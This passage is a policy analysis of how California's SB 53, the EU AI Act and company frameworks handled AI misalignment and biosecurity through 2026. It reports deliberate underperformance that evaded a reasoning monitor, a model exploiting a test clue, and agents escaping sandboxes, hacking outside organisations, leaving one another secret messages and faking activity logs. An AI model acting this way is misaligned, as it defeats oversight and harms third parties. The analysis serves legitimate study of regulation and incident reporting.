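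In an OpenAI experiment that matters for biology as well as misalignment, researchers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous capabilities and to hide that it was doing so. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably.

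Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and OpenAI did not report that the model had hidden its abilities on its own initiative. Still, a biological score is reliable only if the model was trying and was solving the problem as set. OpenAI retired one biological test partly because earlier versions of the model had found a clue to the answer in the name of a software variable. Even a regulator who cared only about biological weapons would therefore need some assessment of misalignment to know how far to trust the biology scores. This is a better technical reason to put both dangers in one rule than the hope that methods from biology will transfer, though it becomes urgent only once models can deceive their testers.

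The safeguards against misalignment had another origin. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, both inside the company and for customers. The model also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI said its framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's hacking ability and its capacity to act autonomously. Its analysis of hacking risk covers attacks that the model starts without a malicious user. The biological analysis mentions autonomous agents among the possible threats, but the safeguards it describes (refusals, blocked answers and banned accounts) are aimed at people. At OpenAI, then, concern about hacking led to the broader oversight that the argument for starting with biology expected biological risk to prompt.

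### Anthropic's verdicts on risk

Anthropic states its conclusions about misalignment as an overall judgement of risk. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) assessed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and "high-stakes misalignment" together under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It concluded that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk from releasing it remained low with the safeguards in place. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

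A verdict of this kind is more useful to an official than a list of percentages because it addresses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it is harder to check, because two careful readers of the same evidence could disagree about whether a risk is "low" or "very low" and neither could prove the other wrong.

Comparisons with earlier models make checking even harder. Equal capability is weak evidence about misalignment, which is also a problem with the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. Mythos Preview is also an awkward reference point because, of the Claude models in the British institute's tests, it most often continued another model's sabotage. Anthropic did, however, examine Opus 5's alignment as well as its capability.

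The September release shows why safeguards against misuse do little about misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic can vary those limits by customer, but if the underlying model had aims of its own, both products would have them.

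The table sets the two companies' published assessments side by side.

| Company and danger | Threshold | Published result | Main safeguards | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | High and Critical levels | High as a precaution, below Critical | Refusals, blocked answers, banned accounts | SecureBio |
| OpenAI, misalignment | No level of its own | Mostly lower rates of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring, and alignment tests before internal use | British institute, Apollo Research |
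| Anthropic, biology | Set in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk low with safeguards (Opus 4.8) | Limits on biology tasks (Fable 5.1) | Biosecurity specialists, on early models |
| Anthropic, misalignment | The policy requires an assessment | Alignment risk "very low" (Fable 5) | Monitoring of coding work, security of weights | British institute, on earlier models |

The table records what the companies chose to disclose, so a company that ran excellent tests but published little would look worse than one that published everything about poor tests. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards summarises an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. There is good reason to withhold those details, but without them outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Both companies in the table also decide which outsiders may test their models before release.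 The table covers only these two companies, so it is no guide to practice at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Published results can also change. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the model's system card. It added a warning that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, and it removed a chart that had caused confusion about how often the model thinks about its graders.

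### Did the law or company policy produce these assessments?

Most of this work on misalignment began before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In a pilot report on "sabotage risk", Anthropic (2025) examined harm caused largely by a model's own actions, using evidence mainly from Claude Opus 4. It deliberately left out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, including the usual case of biological misuse. Anthropic regarded loss of control as a somewhat narrower set of outcomes, which it expected to arise through sabotage.

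In November 2025 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 that included sabotage capability and the model's awareness of being evaluated. It listed this assessment separately from the tests that its Responsible Scaling Policy required. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In its report on Opus 4.8, six months after the Opus 4.5 assessment, Anthropic included misalignment among the subjects it assessed under the policy.

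The main change at Anthropic was that misalignment, which the company had studied alongside its required tests, became a subject it reported among them. SB 53 may have encouraged this, since it requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. But Anthropic also rewrote its policy in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and the EU code had contained a similar provision since the previous summer. These events are too close together to show which of them caused the change, though Anthropic was already studying misalignment before either set of rules was introduced.

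OpenAI had also studied covert misbehaviour with Apollo Research in 2025. Its monitoring of Astra goes well beyond that research, but OpenAI attributed the stricter controls to the July hacking incident and Astra's abilities, not to rules from California or the EU.

The laws still matter because a company can abandon a voluntary assessment when it becomes expensive or embarrassing, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Within weeks of the law taking effect, a campaign group accused OpenAI of violating its own framework.

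### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) records that the company treated the model as High in biology, like other recent models, but not in AI self-improvement. It was the first OpenAI model rated High for hacking.

That last rating caused the dispute. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

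OpenAI denied this and told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had included this explanation in the system card. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability.

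The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the framework ambiguous. The critics' most persuasive point is that even if OpenAI was right about both autonomy and the framework's ambiguity, it could have amended the wording before the release. Instead, it published its preferred interpretation alongside the model that this interpretation excused.

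The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the February complaint, and no finding or penalty appears to have become public since. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The attorney general did announce an investigation of that hack, but it is separate from the complaint.

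The complaint is still the clearest example of SB 53 applying to misalignment. OpenAI had written a commitment about deceptive models, probably months before the law existed, and the law gave the state a way to enforce it. The commitment was tied to hacking. OpenAI had also been treating models as High in biology since the previous July, but neither side argued that that rating required protection against a deceptive model.

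### Whether anyone is complying

"It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026, according to Mission Local. She meant that the state did not know, and she did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Her committee had analysed the bill twice, and if she could not tell whether companies were complying, few people outside the companies and the executive branch could.

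Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and a report on its latest model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published both. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, because the company holds the evidence and the legislature removed the independent audits that would have examined it. The Midas Project found a possible violation only because OpenAI had published both the commitment and the rating that seemed to trigger it.

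*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, still listed how much detail to require of frameworks and which companies to cover among the decisions facing California. It describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims, and it concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES, so the office is at least acquiring some expertise.

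SB 53 gives companies a reason to limit their commitments until the state can verify more. A developer that writes a vague framework and follows it complies with the law, while one that makes a precise promise about deceptive models and then misses a deadline may face a fine. The problem is worse for misalignment than for biology. Readers can compare a vague biological threshold with the expert scores that other companies publish, but misalignment has no agreed benchmark for such a comparison.

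## The incidents of 2026: what the reporting rules caught

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into or took over computer systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in a test. These incidents gave outsiders their first real chance to see whether the new reporting rules work for loss of control, and the rules caught little. None of the four incidents described here clearly triggered a duty to report under SB 53. In the EU, OpenAI formally reported one case, did not report another, and may or may not have reported a third. All four involved hacking or something close to it, and none involved biology.

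### Four incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

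Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It had found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models with internet access, and that none of them had escaped or tried to.

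From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to leave results and clues for later agents. Some also tried to bypass their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. Four researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

The last case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

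Only the Hugging Face agents are known to have broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. A model that thinks a real company is a practice target may also believe it is doing what its testers asked. The wiki agents mostly used a site built for others to edit. All four incidents would probably count as deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, because the harm was limited and people could contain it.

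| Incident | How the public learned of it | Duty to report under SB 53 | What the EU's AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim disclosed the breach, then OpenAI disclosed its part | Arguable; Cal OES said no | A briefing and a formal report |
| Three organisations | Anthropic announced it after a review | No clause clearly applies | A briefing before the announcement |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and the press | No clause clearly applies | Accounts conflict |
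| RubyGems | Outside researchers | No clause clearly applies | No formal report by 18 September |

Regulators were not the first to tell the public about any of these incidents, and later disclosures followed the same pattern. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

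These cases are few and are not a fair sample. Three of the four in the table involve OpenAI, perhaps because its controls were worse, it ran more agents, or outsiders happened to look there. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned against concluding that the others had had none. Incidents at Google and Meta have since become public. All the known cases also left traces on somebody else's computers. If a model misled its developer without affecting anyone else's systems, no outsider would have reason to report it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often that happens. They also can't be used to calculate a rate, because developers have not published how many comparable tests ran without trouble, apart from the total Anthropic gave for its own review.

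### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". SB 53 sets the threshold in four clauses, which do not all lead to the same conclusion about the breach, and neither remark identifies the clause it failed to meet.

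The clauses on access to model weights and on loss of control apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, although the loss-of-control clause otherwise describes the Hugging Face breach well. A third clause applies only if a catastrophic risk has come about and caused harm. Snow was right about these three clauses, because nobody has reported an injury from the breach or losses close to the law's billion-dollar threshold.

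The deception clause applies even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED overlooks this clause when it describes SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED also reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local similarly describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

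Both accounts interpret the exclusion too broadly. It applies only to the deception clause, and only when an evaluation is designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Asking a model to break into a practice target is different from asking it to mislead the testers, so deception during a hacking test can still be reportable. OpenAI could reply that running this type of test with the filters off invites a model to defeat any controls it meets, but the agents also attacked targets outside the exercise, which weakens that reply.

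There is some evidence of deception. METR's outside investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. False logs are an obvious way to defeat monitoring and a clear example of the deception the law addresses. But METR published its findings on 26 August, sixteen days after the hearing, so Cal OES may have reached its view before it knew about the logs.

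The remaining condition is an increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and threatened nobody's life. An official could answer that about 700 agents had joined an attack on another company without being told to, and that agents able to do this while falsifying their records have much of the capability needed for a far more damaging attack. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, so the dispute is only about how much harm was foreseeable. The breach was arguably reportable. The exclusion for evaluations does not support Snow's conclusion, which is best understood as a judgement that the risk was too small.

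Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, since the bill required reporting of autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. But the behaviour also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale.

A better comparison is with the July 2025 version of SB 53, before legislators removed financial damage from the clause on loss of control. Hugging Face must have spent money stopping and investigating the intrusion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under that version, without anyone having to speculate about catastrophes.

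Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that, when SB 53 passed, no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report. Legislators had evidently written the thresholds for worse events than any that had yet occurred. High thresholds are a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but they keep regulators from hearing about the smaller failures that come first. New York and Illinois will have the same problem from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of an incident, and conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

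### What the EU learned, and from whom

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their incidents before going public. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately and would supply more information. OpenAI also formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a reporting rule working roughly as intended.

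But OpenAI had little chance of keeping that breach quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The cases that no victim had publicised are a better test of the reporting duty, and OpenAI's record on them is worse. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

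Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, an ABC Color article about the wiki quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but the quoted words do not specify which incident it covered. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face, which would explain the difference.

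Lawyers also disagree on whether OpenAI had to report anything. Fischer and Presta observe that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the breach caused none of the harms the definition lists. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

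The case for reporting is stronger for OpenAI, because it signed the code of practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. But even a signatory could argue that it didn't have to report the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Agents that write on a site open to editing may not have breached anything, and an attempt to exploit a flaw is at most a near miss, for which the code sets no reporting deadline. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report serious incidents rather narrowly.

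The gap matters because the agents began using the wiki on 11 May and targeted RubyGems the same month, well before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported either case promptly, the AI Office could have asked about the company's containment of its agents while there was still time to improve it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it is unclear how much the company understood then about what its agents were doing.

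The outside investigation did not settle this. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but pointed out that it hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures. Deadlines under SB 53 and the EU code start when the developer learns of an incident, so a regulator needs to know what the company knew and when. A developer that chooses its own investigators can leave that question out of the investigation.

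### Does the AI Act cover tests?

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents began in tests, and some lawyers think this puts them outside the AI Act. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an article on the AI incident-tracking website Bot Mutiny, summarises Euronews's report on the dispute. The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities, and that its drafters had not envisaged agents escaping from tests.

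The Commission accepts part of this argument. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Regnier also said in La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* that the Act could apply to a provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control had consequences for the European market.

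A detail in OpenAI's statement, quoted by KQED, helps the Commission. The company said the models involved included "GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was no longer a pre-release model. If Sol was already on the EU market, its provider had continuing duties towards it under the Act, and a claim that everything happened before release would cover only the other model. The legal question remains open, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

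Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, agree with the critics about what the Act covers but want the opposite result. They complained that it does not apply to research, development or tests, leaving people and companies in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments, and they called for lawmakers to close the gap. Benifei also maintains that the Act anticipated incidents in which agents get out of control. Both claims could be true, since legislators can foresee a danger and still write a rule that applies too late to cover it.

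The testing exemption is much less of a problem for biological misuse, because few people have access to a model before its release. Even on the Commission's broader reading, the Act applies only if there is some effect on the EU market, so an agent that sabotaged its developer's research in California would probably remain outside the Act until the damage spread to that market.

### Requests, inquiries and proposals

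All four incidents happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so at the time it could not have fined a company for failing to report them. When enforcement began, the Commission named both CBRN incidents and loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

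Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set, covering training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the information is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

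Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told journalists in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. On 9 October she met the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which includes Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The experts told her that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

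Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, described the Commission as investigating both companies. The AI Office had reportedly found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the report and that Virkkunen had not named the companies in her speech that day. But she had told the scientific panel that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. "Investigation" may mean little more than formal questions with a possible fine for bad answers. Euronews did not report that the office had found either company in breach of the Act.

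The Commission then requested further details from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had described in its account of GPT-6 Astra.

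Formal powers do not guarantee access to the models. La Gazette France reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad. Several campaign groups, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to use all of the Act's powers, including fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models. Officials get nearly all their information about these incidents from the developers, the victims or volunteers, a weakness that such checks would address.

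American authorities have relied mostly on general powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records, with little success according to Mission Local. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The federal hacking statute is hard to apply to these events because it requires proof that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, it is hard to identify a responsible person.

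In a post on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

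Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom in 2025, writing that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection has limited force as long as SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, but it would become serious if legislators extended the new duties to all developers.

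The proposal is useful because developers cannot report events they never noticed. But monitoring alone would not have led OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to Cal OES, since OpenAI already knew about the breach and the state judged it too minor to report. Legislators would also have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. They could restore the reference to financial damage or, more simply, make any unauthorised entry into an outside system reportable.

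In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks for later laws to use. By that standard, its first summer went badly, because the law played no part in making the period's most informative event public. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and they list how to sort incident reports among the design choices still to be made.

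The forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes a federal bill that would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The bill sponsor's summary lists California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws affected. The bill has duties of its own, but the post warns that the override does not depend on them. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws would stay overridden and nothing would replace them.

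### Biological misuse after the incidents

It is unclear whether anyone has reported a case of biological misuse under either regime. SB 53 reports go to Cal OES, not to the public, so a lack of news is weak evidence that none has been filed. Such reports are also unlikely, because neither regime clearly requires one when a developer stops a would-be attacker before anyone is hurt.

Officials have nevertheless described biological weapons as a future danger. According to Rhein-Zeitung, Virkkunen said in her October interview that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, and warned that powerful models might in future help to develop biological weapons or fall into terrorists' hands. Ziosi and colleagues also draw on cybersecurity when they write that hypothetical risks have become documented ones, citing models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised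 access to outside databases.

The incidents seem to have changed more minds about oversight of misalignment than the earlier rules on weapons had. The clearest example is OpenAI, which adopted its precautions on biology in the summer of 2025 but still opposed SB 53. In 2026, about a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, it asked the state to strengthen the law. By then the company had an interest in looking responsible, so it may not have been sincere, but the embarrassment that prompted its request came from AI agents' hacking.

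After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Virkkunen argued for an agreement on the grounds that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report.

In Brussels, however, the AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic because the Act had given it powers over systemic risks in general, and those powers would have begun on 2 August even if no agent had escaped. The office would probably have sent some requests for information anyway, as it did on copyright. The escapes gave it specific events to ask about, and gave the companies reason to expect that it would read their answers closely. California's law also named loss of control, but its reporting clauses were too narrow to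 cover the events, and there the incidents mainly exposed that gap.

The new attention also covers only part of misalignment. Most of the official questions so far concern agents that break into other people's computers, a kind of misbehaviour that victims notice. The main exception is the Commission's question about models that are becoming harder to monitor, which concerns what a model might do without anyone outside the company, or perhaps inside it, finding out.
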